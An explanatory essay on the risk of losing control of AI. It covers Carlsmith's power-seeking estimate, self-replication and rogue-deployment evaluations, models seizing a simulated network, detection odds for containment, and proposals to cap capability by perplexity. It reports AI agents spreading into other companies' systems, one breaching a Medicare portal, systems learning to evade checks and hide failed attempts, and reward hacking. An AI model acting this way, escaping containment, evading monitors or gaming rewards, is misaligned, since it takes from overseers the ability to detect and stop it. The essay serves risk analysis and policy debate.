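The main reason to think that *g* could be above 1 is that more computing makes an AI agent more capable, which could help it get more computing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, points out that this makes an AI agent different from a human adversary. Better AI research would add to the effect. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development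 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An Anthropic co-founder said it was hard to tell how much of the speedup was due to AI. Experiments with self-modifying agents have so far produced large gains mainly on narrow tasks.

A system might also avoid most resistance. Carlsmith notes that it could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. People would have little reason to stop a supplier they like, and by the time they had a reason, they might depend on it.

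### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's report was an early attempt to estimate the probability that every premise in the argument is true, from building dangerous systems to a catastrophe by 2070. It concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

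| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
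| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The result was about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

The fifth premise is about compounding. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly what six Hurricane Katrinas would do, and people would respond to it. Carlsmith gave this premise a 40 percent probability, which implies that he thought humanity was more likely than not to keep its power even after that much damage.

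The main criticism of multiplying such estimates is what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People rarely give a premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower final estimate. Five premises at 80 percent each give 33 percent, and ten give 11 percent, even if the ten are the original five each split in two. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate a later one. In a world where AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, many safeguards would have failed, and the fifth premise might look much more likely than it does now. Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

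Carlsmith discusses all of these problems. He would add a percentage point or two for routes that the premises miss, and he gives versions of the argument with fewer steps. But he replies that a short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many separate things have to happen. He also says his estimate might be too high, because specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he talks to about the subject are already worried about it.

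The estimate is very sensitive to the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises it from 5 to 12 percent, and subtracting ten lowers it to just under 2 percent. Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave a range from about 1 to about 40 percent. The premises are more useful than their product because they show where people disagree. The first two look much more likely in 2026 than they did in 2021, because companies now sell agents that plan and AI systems beat expert persuaders. Treating both as certain and leaving the others unchanged gives about 10 percent. Nearly all the remaining disagreement is about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power and whether people could stop ones that do.

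### Can models support themselves?

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives success rates for some of the skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time across 11 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

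The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. A real attempt would need every stage to work in sequence without anyone noticing. For example, a system with a 60 percent chance at each of four stages would get through them all about 13 percent of the time. The true chance could be higher, because a system might try again after a failure, or lower, because the tests are simplified and a failure might alert someone. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at that time.

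Those figures are more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged that existing systems could not combine the necessary skills over long periods in the real world.

Tests also provide little evidence about whether a system could earn enough to cover its costs, which determines *g* in the rented-server example. *SOCK* (2025), another test of self-replication, leaves out earning money and buying computing power because they are too complex to simulate, even though it treats them as central to the more advanced kinds of replication. Completing a simplified purchase in a test also doesn't show that a system could run a business that makes a profit every month.

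The most capable models, called frontier models, are the hardest to move. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that a rogue frontier model would have to steal or recreate its own weights and might need a lot of specialised hardware to run. Smaller models can run on ordinary machines, where they are much harder to contain. For now, they are less capable than frontier models, but they keep getting better.

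METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*. METR had access to the companies' best internal models, so this is better evidence than a test of public models. However, any company could have withdrawn from the exercise without METR saying so.

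METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The Hugging Face incident in July, in which agents spread into another company's systems but lasted only days, fits both METR's conclusion and its warning. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, the network had no human defenders, and a setup error helped the models.

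### The case for containment

Defenders can stop the growth without stopping every step. Suppose that at each step there is a probability *d* that someone notices and shuts the system down completely. On average, each gain is then *g*(1 − *d*) times the last. If *g* is 1.1, a detection rate of just over 9 percent per step brings this factor below 1. At 20 percent, the average total approaches about 8 times the first gain.

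Rare attempts that get much further than average matter a lot. If a system has a 20 percent chance of being caught at each step, it has about a 1 percent chance of getting through 20 steps, so about a dozen out of a thousand independent attempts would get that far. The chances at each step also may not be independent, because a system that evades one check may evade the next in the same way.

Early attempts are probably the easiest to catch. *Signals in the Noise* suggests that they may leave obvious traces, but that a more capable agent may learn to leave fewer. Carlsmith warns that as systems get better at predicting which attempts will fail, they may make fewer failed attempts, and people could wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away.

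He also argues that a system's ability should be judged against the defences of its own time. By the time AI systems can do much more, defenders will have better AI too, including specialised systems and others they have reason to trust. Defenders also start with advantages that a rogue system lacks, such as physical control of the machines and legal backing.

AISI's network test had no security team, so it doesn't show that the models could have avoided one. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's caution that a real attacker would also have to get into the network and avoid or outpace the people defending it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said such attacks are detectable, but that this helps only if defenders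 react in time. A timely reaction isn't guaranteed, since OpenAI took about two months to notice that one of its own agents had breached Australia's Medicare portal.

Organisations can also make their systems harder to attack. Haigh's advice includes disconnecting systems from the internet if they don't need it, fixing flaws in exposed systems within hours instead of days, replacing old equipment and testing backups. These steps don't require a scientific breakthrough, but they take time and money. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to reach similar hacking ability during 2027. A company can monitor and switch off a model on its own servers, but not copies that people have downloaded.

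Societies sometimes respond well to a bad experience. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, and as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, new curbs followed, including circuit breakers that halt trading automatically. Carlsmith gives climate change as a less encouraging example. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, and the problem is still getting worse. He also considers a system with so many hidden copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. They might decide that removing it would do more harm than leaving it, and let it keep some of its power.

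### Capping capability itself

Another approach is to limit how capable AI systems become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before exceeding each limit, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor its models.

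Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, to be used alongside other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Before a language model learns to be an assistant, it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. To measure the result, researchers give the model *N* tokens of text that it hasn't seen and calculate

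L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tᵢ)

where p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is called the loss, perplexity is e to the power L, and lower values of both mean better predictions.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing important new mathematics after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. Nobody can predict from the loss alone what a model will be able to do, which is an argument for stopping at agreed points to check.

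Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and published Anthropic's own figures. But he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The biggest is that reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using an index of general capability on which higher is better:

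| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also expects that developers could game the measure once it became a target, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them to use more reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could make models less safe, because flawed scoring can reward cheating, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face incident.

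Perplexity is also difficult to compare across companies because it depends on how a developer divides text into tokens and on the data it uses, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He still considers it useful as one measure among several, which is also how Altman and Brockman describe it. Kaplan's objections are therefore strongest against a limit that relies mainly on loss. He would rather combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also suggests a waiting period before a company uses a new model internally to build its successor.

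Even if capability could be measured perfectly, capping it would not prevent other kinds of growth. A model just below the cap could still gain permissions, earn money and run in a million copies, so the cap would have to be combined with limits on access and computing power.

The limits would also need someone to enforce them. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone that would let developers pass the first limit, how to measure it or who would check, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards.

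ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would be less likely to overtake them than many people think. It estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slower American progress would give them less to learn from, and they are also short of chips. But if Chinese labs hadn't agreed to the limit, they could still pass it eventually, and the delay would help only if better safeguards were ready by then.
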